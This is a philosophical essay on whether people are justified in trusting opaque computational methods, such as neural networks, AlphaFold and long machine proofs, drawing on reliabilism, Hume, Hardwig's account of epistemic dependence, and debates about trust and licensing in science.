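Appel and Haken had worked partly in this way. Their early program for moving charge began to find strategies that they considered cleverer than their own, but they eventually discarded the program and carried out the final procedure by hand. In the reductions, however, the computer's output was part of the justification.

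Duede's solution works only where people have an independent way to justify the result. His counterexample is protein structure prediction, where scientists treat the network's output as the finding, so the network's opacity makes it harder to evaluate the reasons for that finding. He might reconsider if someone gave a compelling reason to trust such outputs that depended neither on understanding the network nor on its accuracy on test data, but he assumes nobody has yet. A proof of 17 million lines raises a similar problem because, although people can inspect any line, the machine has supplied the justification as well as the idea. A mathematician who insisted on a human argument would have to treat the theorem as a very well supported conjecture and keep looking for a proof that someone could read.

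## The view that a reliable method is enough

A biologist who needs the shape of a protein for next month's experiment usually cannot wait for a theory of how proteins fold, so she uses the shape that a neural network predicts. Reliabilists hold that she can be fully justified in believing the prediction if the method behind it mostly gives true answers. On this view, nobody has to follow the network's reasoning, just as a child can use a calculator without being able to multiply.

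### Justification without an argument

The best-known version of this theory comes from the American philosopher Alvin Goldman's paper *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), which several philosophers later saw as a turning point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. Goldman observes that wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation, which produce unjustified beliefs, often lead to error. The beliefs we consider justified come from processes such as perception, memory and good reasoning, and are mostly true. He concludes that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it. Some processes are more reliable than others, so justification comes in degrees. Someone who watches a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because close looks mislead people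 less often. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false, and Goldman does not say exactly how reliable the process must be.

Earlier philosophers often assumed that a person with a justified belief can say what justifies it. Goldman drops this assumption. He gives the example of someone who once had excellent evidence for a belief and has since forgotten that evidence. She can't defend the belief, but Goldman holds that it is still justified because of how she acquired and kept it.

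On this view, not every true belief is justified, even in mathematics. Goldman imagines a man called Nelson who believes a very complex mathematical truth. The belief cannot be false, since mathematical truths hold necessarily, but Nelson is not justified because he reached it by muddled reasoning. Goldman notes that Nelson neither reasoned properly nor appealed to a trustworthy authority. Locke would have accepted only proper reasoning as a justification.

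People also have to take account of evidence against a method. In another of Goldman's examples, Jones's parents convincingly but falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken, but he continues to trust the memories. They are genuine, so a reliable process produced his beliefs. Goldman nevertheless says the beliefs are unjustified, because Jones would have given them up if he had used his evidence properly. Similarly, a biologist with good evidence that a program fails on a certain family of proteins is not justified in trusting its prediction for one of them, even if that prediction happens to be correct.

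Applying the theory to machines takes a further step, because Goldman counted only processes inside a person's nervous system, though with some hesitation. He also thought that a person who believes whatever the Pope asserts would not be justified in those beliefs, even if the Pope were infallible. He suggested excluding processes that work only on beliefs with a particular content, such as "the Pope asserts this". A person who believes whatever one particular program prints seems to be in the same position. But Goldman added in a note that if people learned from experience that wishful thinking came true, and based their beliefs on that experience, they would be justified. Users of a program can likewise infer from its record that it is usually right. They then have a reason for relying on it, which is all that the weak form of internalism requires. So in practice, many internalists and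 reliabilists can agree that a great deal depends on the record.

### Hume and the merchants' accounts

Reliabilists can also point out that following an argument is a fallible method. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume observes that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes. He therefore thinks people should judge a demonstration partly by how often they have been right or wrong before, and partly by how intricate it is. A mathematician becomes more confident in a new proof each time he goes over it, more confident still when his friends approve it, and most confident when the whole learned world does. Hume takes this gradual increase to show that the confidence was always a matter of probability.

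Hume compares mathematicians with merchants, who seldom rely on an accountant's skill alone when the accounts are long. They arrange the accounts so that mistakes show up. Hume was probably thinking of double-entry bookkeeping, in which a clerk records every transaction twice and the totals have to match.

Small risks add up, as they do in Descartes' long deductions. A reader who judges each step correctly 99.99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a mistake, if the mistakes are independent. To have a 95 per cent chance of reading 17 million one-step lines without a mistake, the reader would need an error rate of about one in 330 million lines.

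More readers help a lot if they make different mistakes. The first reader makes one mistake on average in those 10,000 steps. If a second reader catches nine out of ten of the remaining mistakes, the chance that none are left rises from about 37 to about 90 per cent, and a third reader of the same quality raises it to about 99 per cent. Hume said something similar about the approval of friends. Goldman concedes a related problem for his own theory in a note, where he says that a series of fairly reliable processes can be very unreliable as a whole, although his rules would still count the final belief as justified. He answers that he was describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that philosophers could make the rules stricter. Anyone who applies reliabilism to very long arguments has to make them stricter by judging the reliability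 of the whole chain.

Hume also argued that there is no exact point at which knowledge gives way to probability. Anyone can shorten a long sum, one number at a time, until only two numbers remain, and nobody can say at which length certainty begins. If he is right, reading a short proof and trusting a long calculation differ only in degree. His argument is a good reply to people who demand certainty, but it is less effective against people who value a proof because it shows them why the theorem is true, since even a fallible reader can see why.

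Hume then took the argument too far. Any estimate of one's own reliability may be mistaken, and so may the estimate of that estimate, and he claimed that each new doubt must reduce the original confidence until none is left. But an estimate can be too low as well as too high. Someone who thinks she is right 90 per cent of the time, but admits that the true figure might equally be 85 or 95, should still expect to be right 90 per cent of the time. Hume accepted that nobody can believe the sceptical conclusion, and used the argument to support his view that belief does not come from reasoning alone.

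### Judging a program from outside

In Hume's examples, people can always redo the calculation, however badly. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argues that this is no longer true in many sciences. On some questions computers are now better authorities than people, so a theory of knowledge based entirely on human abilities no longer fits these sciences. Humphreys uses the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the resulting problem of how people can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

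Scientists already rely on instruments that detect what human senses cannot, and in an earlier book Humphreys compared computers with these instruments. *Extending Ourselves*, a review of that book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes computing devices as the numerical analogues of empirical instruments. The comparison has a limit, because a neural network may have no theory behind it comparable to the optics behind a telescope. A telescope's makers understand optics even if the astronomer who uses it does not, and Humphreys thought this built-in theory was a large part of what made instruments trustworthy.

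The philosopher Juan Durán, of Delft University of Technology, has tried to explain how people can judge such programs without looking inside them. He and Nico Formanek set out a theory called computational reliabilism in 2018, mainly for computer simulations. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) extends it to machine learning. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing a program's output if and only if it came from a reliable system, one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. He says reliability is a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, and not just a track record.

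Durán sorts the evidence for this tendency, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types:

- Technical performance covers how developers collect and clean the data, choose the design, handle errors, and test the program on standard problems and unfamiliar data. It also includes the past successes and failures of the techniques they use. These indicators show how accurate the program is and how well it copes with new data. Durán's example of a bad record is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients radiation overdoses.
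- Computer-based scientific practice covers the knowledge that experts bring to the program and its links with established theories and concepts. These indicators bear on whether accurate outputs mean what scientists take them to mean.
- The social construction of reliability covers debates among scientists, attempts to replicate results, and checks on whether an output fits with what else they know. Through these, a scientific community decides how much evidence it needs and which errors it can tolerate.

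Durán illustrates the social process with the arthritis drug baricitinib. In 2020 researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical data for links between drugs, genes and diseases, to identify it as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Another scientist warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers accepted that this limited who should take it, and later laboratory tests supported their main conclusion.

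To show that accuracy is not enough, Durán discusses a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC. This means that, given one photograph from each group, it would rank the criminal's higher about 95 per cent of the time, though Durán takes it to mean that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had probably found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that nobody could justifiably believe its verdicts, however accurate, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network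 had no connection with any research on these.

His conclusion about the network seems right, but there is a simpler explanation. About 40 per cent of the photographs showed people who were convicted of crimes or wanted for them. Suppose the network did classify 95 per cent of each group correctly, and somebody used it on 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 others, so about five in six of those flagged would be innocent. Durán himself doubts that the accuracy would survive a larger and more varied set of photographs. The example therefore shows that one accuracy figure from one collection of data cannot establish reliability, but not that a program tested widely and well would also need a theory. Background knowledge may matter mostly because it helps people identify which further tests a program is likely to fail.

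Durán also admits that indicators can conflict and that he has no general rule for ranking them. Buijsman and Durán (2024) concede in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that the theory does not settle when a model is reliable, or for what range of cases. People have to work this out for each application.

### AlphaFold's blind trials

The strongest evidence for reliabilism about machines comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists want to know the shape because it affects what the protein does. Finding it in the laboratory is slow and expensive. By 2020 the main public archive held about 170,000 structures. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, had predicted more than 200 million by 2024.

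AlphaFold became known through a competition called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined, or will soon determine, but have not yet published. Teams submit their predictions before the structures are published, and assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results. The main score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

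In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 over all the proteins, and 87.0 in the hardest category. The organisers informally regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory results. In a 2021 paper in Nature, DeepMind's researchers reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein backbone, over 87 protein domains, the units into which CASP divides proteins for scoring. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

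Nobody had to understand the network to get these scores. The answers came from laboratory measurements that did not depend on AlphaFold, and they were unpublished, so the entrants could not have copied them. The organisers, not the developers, chose the questions. Duede wanted grounds for trusting such predictions beyond accuracy on test data. Blind trials still measure accuracy on test data, but the data are much better than developers can usually provide for themselves.

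Philosophers have drawn different conclusions. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a preprint revised in 2025, argues that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows in an appropriate way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
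3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

Scientists treat AlphaFold's structures as known and rarely test them individually, which supports the first claim. But no human knows a general principle of folding from which these structures follow. If the second claim is true, any such principle must be in the network, where nobody can read it. Under the third claim, it then cannot be scientific knowledge. Zakharova gives up the third claim. She relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who thinks that science can know things no individual scientist knows, as long as it can filter out false claims and use the results in further work. On her view, even a principle hidden in AlphaFold could be part of scientific knowledge.

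A reliabilist would more naturally give up the second claim. Zakharova considers a weaker version of it, which would also allow predictions made from enough data by methods that filter out falsehoods. She replies that this only shows that AlphaFold is reliable, which everybody in the debate already accepts. But a reliabilist thinks reliability is what justifies the predictions, so her reply assumes the point in dispute. Her solution also requires AlphaFold to have learned something like a principle of folding, and she admits that it might have learned shortcuts instead.

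She has two better arguments against relying on a record alone. She imagines a "science guru" with a good record of predicting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If a good record were enough, she says, the guru's predictions would be scientific knowledge, and we ought to give the guru the prize. The prize is a distraction, because people win it for making discoveries, not simply for knowing things. Still, many people will hesitate to call the predictions knowledge when nobody knows how the guru makes them. They know more about AlphaFold, because its developers trained it on measured protein structures and other scientists study its errors.

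Her other argument compares the predictions with a lottery. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins would almost certainly be right to believe that her own will lose, but she does not know that it will. This is a problem for the view that high reliability is sufficient for knowledge, but less of one for the claim that people are justified in relying on AlphaFold. The two cases differ in an important way, because every ticket has the same odds, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the particular protein's sequence. Laboratory methods also sometimes make mistakes, and few people conclude from this that crystallographers know no structures.

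Other philosophers see less need for new principles. *Of opaque oracles* uses AlphaFold to argue that relying on opaque networks creates no new problem for theories of how researchers depend on one another. It replies to Inkeri Koskinen, who argued that such networks pose a special problem for the widespread view that researchers must trust one another to cope with opacity, because nobody understands all that a network has learned. In *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge*, Song says that AlphaFold's reliability comes from its connections with other scientific work and with the scientific community, not from a match between its results and the things they describe. Those connections do explain how anybody could test AlphaFold, but Song's claim is hard to accept as it stands because CASP scores measure how closely predictions match the structures that laboratories find.

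The scores also depend on how closely new proteins resemble those used in training. Buijsman and Durán cite biologists who attribute AlphaFold 2's success to the fact that science already had a nearly complete library of the shapes that single protein domains take, so new proteins were rarely very different from those. They also cite its accurate prediction of the shape of a single haemoglobin chain, a fold that would never exist in nature on its own or without the iron-containing molecule it holds. AlphaFold 2 had learned the results of folding without learning the process that produces them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts structures that include other kinds of molecules, so this limitation is partly specific to the older version, but the general point about unfamiliar cases still holds.

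### What a clean record can establish

Suppose a program has answered 3,000 test questions, all correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. When p is 0.1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent, and it is smaller for any higher failure rate. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. After n tests without a failure, the corresponding limit is roughly 3/n.

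This rule is hard to meet, because showing that failures occur less than once in a million answers takes about three million tests without a failure. Even if AlphaFold had made no serious errors on CASP's 87 domains, those results alone would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 3.4 per cent. A failure rate of just 0.1 per cent would mean 200,000 wrong structures among 200 million.

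The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases people will use the program for. It also assumes that failures are independent, that the scoring is correct, and that nobody trains the program on the test questions beforehand or changes it afterwards. Suppose the 3,000 tests include only the kinds of case that make up 95 per cent of future uses. The program could pass every test and still fail on all of the other 5 per cent. Its overall failure rate would then be at least 5 per cent, about 50 times the limit that the tests seemed to establish.

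This has happened with climate models. Researchers trained a neural network to imitate part of a detailed physical model that takes far more computing time, and the network did well on its test cases. But Buijsman and Durán report that it failed when sea surface temperatures rose by more than 4 degrees Celsius, which was outside the range it was trained on. The failure mattered because people use climate models to study conditions that nobody has observed yet. The researchers could detect it because they still had the physical model to compare the network with.

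A program's reliability can also vary from place to place. According to Durán, Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations even roughly matched those of local doctors. The comparison shows that Watson's American record was a poor guide to how it would fit medical practice elsewhere, though disagreement with doctors does not prove that Watson was wrong each time.

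These examples are a practical form of the generality problem, which Goldman recognised in his own theory. The process behind any belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and its reliability depends on the description. For example, a program might answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 891 of the 900 easy ones (99 per cent) but only 59 of the 100 hard ones. When it answers another hard question, a user will think it 95 per cent reliable if they count all questions, but 59 per cent reliable if they count only hard ones. If the description is so narrow that the process has occurred only once, the process is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. Goldman said that people ordinarily use broad categories, but he could not give an exact rule for choosing them.

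Machines make part of this problem easier. An engineer can specify a program exactly and run it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a witness or a mathematician. She still has to decide which cases are similar enough to count together. The narrowest class with plenty of results is often a sensible choice, but only if someone can recognise the features that matter. With an opaque program, people may not know what makes a case hard for it.

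The difficulty is greatest for questions whose answers people cannot score. A track record can include only questions that people can answer, check or measure, because somebody has to find out which answers were right. These questions will often be easier than the others, and usually more like the material the machine learned from. If a machine solved 3,000 mathematical problems whose solutions experts could check, the experts would still learn little about its error rate on arguments that none of them can follow. Statistics cannot correct for this, because the sample contains no such arguments.

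Scoring errors cause problems even before people reach that point. Suppose a program is wrong once in 1,000 answers, while the experts marking its answers mistakenly reject one correct answer in 100. Over 3,000 questions, they will record about 30 failures that did not happen and at most about three that did. If they accept wrong answers that look convincing, they may miss all the real failures. They can reduce the false alarms by rechecking every answer they reject. But they cannot show that the program is much more reliable than they are unless they have some way of finding out the truth besides their own judgement.

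CASP can check reliability another way, because laboratories can measure a protein's structure whether or not anybody understands the prediction. Zakharova objects that ordinary validation cannot establish reliability for structures that nobody has measured. This is true of each structure taken alone, but laboratories can measure a random sample of them and estimate how often the remaining predictions are wrong. Weather forecasts are also easy to score, since forecasters only have to wait, but a forecast about the next century cannot be scored in time to help the people who need it now. In pure mathematics, no measurement will show that an unread proof is valid.

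### Accurate predictions and justified decisions

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* says that people who use opaque machine learning programs already behave mostly as reliabilists. The paper grants, for the sake of argument, that these programs can be a source of knowledge, but argues that reliability is not enough when a decision also needs moral justification. For those decisions it calls for robust human procedures as a moral "wrapper" around the machine's outputs.

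A medical example that Durán discusses shows why accuracy may not justify a decision. Researchers found that a network trained to predict the risks of pneumonia patients gave those with asthma a low risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but doctors tended to assume that the network compared patients who received the same care, when its predictions actually reflected differences in care. If a hospital sent asthma patients home because their predicted risk was low, it could take away the treatment that had kept their risk low, which would harm them and make the prediction false.

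Failure rates also leave out how bad each failure is and who suffers it. One wrong answer in 1,000 is trivial in a program that recommends films but very serious in a radiotherapy machine. Durán notes that Humphreys worried about errors that are too rare to affect the statistics but serious when they occur. Two programs can also have the same failure rate even if one spreads its errors evenly and the other makes nearly all of them about a single group of people.

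A reliabilist can accept all this and still say that the doctors' beliefs about risk were justified, since the theory is about belief and a decision needs more than a true belief. That answer works well for protein structures, where a wrong prediction mostly wastes a laboratory's time. It is much less satisfying for a prisoner classified as dangerous by a program. She may reasonably want to know what counted against her so that she can dispute it, and she cannot learn that from the program's success with other prisoners.

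## The view that knowledge has always rested on trust in others

Philosophers usually ask what justifies one person's belief, whether they require an argument or only a reliable method. But most people get nearly all their scientific beliefs from other people. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some beliefs he acquired this way, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these, but not for all of them.

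Hardwig considers a layperson who believes a claim because an expert believes it. The layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons, but may be unable to understand or judge the expert's reasons. Hardwig, who struggled with first-year calculus, suspects that he could never follow the evidence for relativity. He argues that the layperson's belief is still rational, because otherwise people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more. He also argues that Kant's advice to think for oneself should not be a general rule, because anyone who followed it on every subject would have crude and untested beliefs.

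Hardwig also claims that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, since the case for it is no stronger after B hears about A's work. This is hard to accept, because a diagnosis from a cardiologist who is right nine times in ten surely gives her patient some evidence. But most of Hardwig's argument rests only on the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. If A turns out to have no good reasons, B was sensible to believe the claim but no longer has any support for it.

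### Ninety-nine authors

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. They fired high-energy photons into a bubble chamber to measure how often the photons produced charmed particles. The equipment took about 50 person-years to build, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that showed charm. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

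Hardwig reduces this kind of work to a chain:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

In an experiment like this one, A might measure the intensity of the beam (m), from which C calculates how many photons entered the chamber (o). B counts the charm events in the photographs (n). D uses n and o to calculate how often a photon produces charm (p), and E reads the result in a journal, so nobody has all the evidence for p.

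Hardwig finds it unattractive to conclude that nobody knows p, because a great deal of modern science would then not be knowledge. He leaves his readers to choose between two other answers. The first is that D and E know p vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding p. The second is that the group knows p although no member does, so each member can say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig thinks the second answer may be easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that a knower must understand a claim and have the evidence for it. Locke's standard would then apply to communities instead of individuals.

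Neither answer allows a link where nobody has any reasons. Hardwig insists that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. If E knows p vicariously, E must depend on people who know m and n directly, and if the group knows p, its members must have the evidence between them. So scientists' constant reliance on one another does not yet show that they can rely on an opaque program in the same way. If such a program supplied m, and nobody could say what supported m, the chain would have no A. The program would have to take the place of either A or one of A's instruments.

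### Proofs that people pass around

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that even mathematicians rely on one another in coming to believe theorems, although anyone with the training can check a proof without trusting its author. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they describe a proof as a message. Its author explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, and they pass it on if they find it interesting. Referees read it, other people restate it in their own terms, and eventually they use the theorem in proofs of their own. Mathematicians become confident in a theorem after enough of this has happened, but most published theorems never get that far.

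They tell a story about two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs. Each knew that one of the proofs had to be wrong and had every motive to find a mistake in the other's, but neither group of experts could find one by reading. A third group then produced another proof that supported the Americans.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were attacking a plan to prove mathematically that computer programs do what they should. They expected these proofs to be so long and dull that nobody would pass them around, and the same objection applies to a machine proof of 17 million lines. But part of the social process can go on without readers. Mathematicians can still derive consequences from the theorem, as they have from the Riemann Hypothesis for generations, and if the theorem is false, they may eventually derive something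 they know to be wrong. This tests the theorem but gives little evidence of whether the proof is valid.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how far mathematicians already rely on one another, because no single person can survey its proof. A finite simple group is one that cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number cannot be factored. According to the theorem, every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in several hundred articles totaling between 10,000 and 15,000 pages.

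Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the project, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but it still had a gap. The part on quasithin groups depended on a typescript of about 800 pages that its author, Geoffrey Mason, had not finished or published. Specialists gradually realised this, while many other mathematicians went on using the theorem. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages. Other mathematicians have been publishing a shorter and more unified proof, volume by volume, since 1994.

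By Hardwig's condition, nobody knew the theorem during those twenty years. People who relied on Gorenstein's announcement had excellent reasons to believe the theorem, and it was true, but nobody in the chain of trust had a complete proof for quasithin groups. People further along the chain could not tell that it was missing. The episode also counts in favour of this system of trust, since specialists found the gap and someone repaired it.

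Aschbacher later judged that any given error remaining in the proof was practically certain to be easy to repair, and concluded that the theorem is almost certainly true. That conclusion depends on how many errors there are. If there were 1,000, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of being beyond repair, the chance of at least one irreparable error would be about 10 per cent. Mathematicians' confidence in the classification rests on the specialists' sense of how its parts fit together as well as on the checking of each step. Nobody has that sense of an argument that a machine found and no person has read.

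### Taking a computer's word

The philosopher Tyler Burge gives the most direct argument for extending this trust to computers. He holds that people are entitled to accept what others tell them if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. They do not first have to show that the speaker is reliable. In 1998 he applied this idea to computers, with the four-colour theorem as his example. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, set out his argument and ask whether it covers modern AI.

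Burge's argument starts with a mathematician who, in the middle of a proof, remembers that she has already proved a lemma. She then uses the lemma, not a premise about how good her memory is, and so papers in mathematics do not discuss memory. Burge concludes that she is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has reason to distrust it, and that her knowledge of the theorem remains a priori. He thinks Appel and Haken could treat their computer the same way, because it carried out their own reasoning, only faster. In his view, they inferred the theorem from the computer's reasoning and did not need Tymoczko's premise that such programs are reliable, though reports of a malfunction would have defeated their entitlement to rely on it.

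The comparison with memory is strained in one respect, because people rely on their memories without testing them first, but Duede and Davey accept that somebody had to test the computer and the program. They reply that the tests only established that the machine was the kind of thing that could do people's reasoning for them, and that the reasoning itself then justified the theorem. Tymoczko's defenders can answer that if nobody should believe the theorem without those tests, the belief depends on experience, whatever one calls its justification.

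Duede and Davey argue that Burge's argument works only if people understand what the machine is doing. Appel and Haken could in principle say which configuration their program was working on and how it was checking it. Nobody can do this for a neural network. Suppose researchers trained one to recognise graphs that can be coloured with four colours, and it never made a mistake in testing. If it then approved every graph needed for the four-colour theorem, the researchers would have strong evidence that the theorem was true, but not a priori knowledge of it. Duede and Davey say much the same about Burge's example of a mathematical genius with an excellent record whose explanations nobody understands.

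Opaque machines can still play a large part. In one case that Duede and Davey describe, a language model wrote and revised programs that searched for large "cap sets", collections of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found one with 512 points, when the previous record was 496. Mathematicians checked the set themselves, so they did not have to take anything on trust. If a proof is too long for people to check, Duede and Davey would have the machine write it out in formal steps and have a second program check each step as a person would. They argue that people can then know the theorem a priori, even if nobody can follow the proof or the process that found it. On this view, people need to trust only the checking program, not the machine that found the proof.

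### Who answers for the machine

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, builds her argument on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between relying on something and trusting someone. A scientist is disappointed when a thermometer breaks, but betrayed when a colleague invents the readings. In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Many philosophers of science now agree that research teams could not work without trust in this moral sense. Scientists often lack the expertise to check their colleagues' work, so they need those colleagues to be honest and careful as well as competent. They also have grounds for this trust, because they train one another, review one another's papers and keep records that others can inspect.

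Trust in instruments fits this view when it rests on trust in the people who made them. Someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers, and a biologist who does not understand her microscope can trust the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that trust in programs that are essentially opaque in Humphreys' sense cannot rest on people in this way, because nobody, including the developers, can take full, informed responsibility for the outputs. This includes responsibility for value judgements. For instance, a program that looks for tumours trades off missed cancers against false alarms, and possibly nobody chose that balance.

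Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small, brightly coloured patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. When they put it in a scene, the classifiers reported a toaster, whatever else was there. A scientist would notice if a program took a seagull for a toaster, but she could easily miss a more plausible mistake.

Koskinen argues that a scientist has to justify a claim in a way that others can examine, whatever went on in her head when she first arrived at it. Koskinen is replying to the objection that human minds are opaque too, and that perhaps a scientist and her program could count as one extended thinker. People do rely on their memories without knowing how memory works, but historians, for example, do not accept recollections without question. With an opaque program, there may be no justification that others can examine.

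This is a good answer, but it also limits her argument. A machine's published proof is a public justification, however strange the process that produced it, so the remaining problem is whether anyone can check it. The argument applies much better to an image classifier or a predicted protein structure, where the program outputs only a result.

Even there, full responsibility may be too much to ask. Drug companies have to answer for medicines that nobody completely understands, and they do this largely by answering for their trials. A developer could likewise vouch for how it tested a program and how often the program failed. D would then learn from an accountable person that the program is wrong in, say, 3 per cent of cases like this one. A colleague who could defend the particular result would give D more, but people can still hold one another to account for a claim about error rates. Koskinen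 concludes that the accepted theory of trust does not fit current practice, not that scientists should give up opaque programs.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

The lack of an accountable person would matter less if a neural network could simply count as an instrument. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that it cannot. He distinguishes instruments that work through a physical process from those that carry out a procedure based on theory. A Geiger counter is the physical kind, because it detects the cascade of electrons that radiation sets off in the gas in its tube. People can trust such a process before they understand it, as Galileo did when he kept improving his telescopes without an adequate theory of how lenses refract light. A neural network runs on a physical computer, but its answer about a protein or a galaxy comes from a mathematical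 function, and the protein or galaxy does not cause the answer the way heat makes mercury expand.

Computer simulations belong to the theoretical kind. Scientists cannot follow every step of a run, but they know which equations the program solves, why the solution method works and when it fails. They also know the arithmetic a trained network performs, but not what principles, if any, it implements, so they cannot predict where those principles would fail.

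On Duede's account, a network does not qualify as an expert either. A physicist may accept a theorem because of the mathematician's reputation and because referees have read the proof. But these are reasons to think that a good proof exists, and they would be worth little without one. Duede is willing to suppose that networks have reasons for their outputs, but nobody could evaluate those reasons in the way researchers assess a colleague's argument. They can measure how the output changes when they alter the input, but this only lets them guess at what the network is responding to.

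Duede still believes that scientists can be justified in relying on these systems. He thinks the justification is of a new kind and comes from studying the network itself by observation and experiment, though he admits that the methods are immature. This differs less from older practice than he suggests. People used thermometers for a long time because the readings matched other signs of heat, which is also a track record. They had better reason to expect mercury to keep behaving the same way than scientists have with a network, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

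His argument about experts also applies more easily to the networks he had in mind, which classify and predict, than to language models that write out arguments. A reader can judge a written argument on its merits, whether or not it describes how the model reached its conclusion. If the argument is good and she can follow it, she has what Duede requires from an expert. If she can't follow it, she has to decide whether to trust the source, as Hardwig's layperson does.

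### Patients, doctors and licences

Laypeople are in that position every day. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that a doctor's reasoning is opaque to most patients, who would need something like medical training to follow it. Patients trust doctors because institutions examine them, license them and can revoke their licences. When experts disagree, a layperson can reasonably go with a large majority of those who trained and worked independently. Ross thinks that opaque AI could earn trust in a similar way, and that demands for transparency are often really demands for trustworthiness. When people's welfare is at stake, she would consider an opaque system only if no transparent process could do the task equally well.

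The comparison shows that it can be reasonable to rely on reasoning one does not understand. But while a doctor's reasoning is opaque to her patients, other doctors can follow it, and some of them sit on the boards that license her. No human can follow the reasoning of an essentially opaque program. Boards judge doctors partly by results, such as their answers to exam questions, and people can test programs in this way too. But an examiner can also ask a candidate why she chose a treatment, and fail her if the reason is bad.

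Ross accepts that AI certification does not yet have the long history that makes medical licensing credible. She tentatively suggests that training epochs might stand in for years of experience. This seems wrong, because an epoch is one pass through the training data, and even a thousand passes do not show how well a program handles new cases. Her proposal to develop several models with different designs and data, and check whether their outputs agree, is more promising. Its value depends on how independent the models are, since models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes.

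### What the institutions would have to do

If knowledge depends on trust, journals, universities and regulators have new work to do when machines contribute to it. A named person has to vouch for each machine contribution and state exactly what they are vouching for. "I have read this proof", "a checking program accepted this proof" and "this model was right in 97 per cent of our tests" are different promises, and readers need to know which one they are relying on. Whoever makes the promise must also keep records that others can inspect, which is difficult when a laboratory treats the details of its model as a trade secret.

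A medical licence covers one doctor for decades, but a company can replace an AI model overnight and keep the same name. A model's licence would therefore have to apply to a particular version and range of tasks, and lapse when either changes. The licensing body would also need the power to withdraw it.

Institutions would also have to fund checking. Aschbacher and Smith wrote more than 1,200 pages to establish part of a theorem that most mathematicians thought was already proved. Few people will do such work if universities reward only new results, and there will be much more of it to do when machines produce new results quickly. Checking also takes specialists, and a field that stops training them because machines can do the research will eventually have nobody who can check the results that others take on trust.

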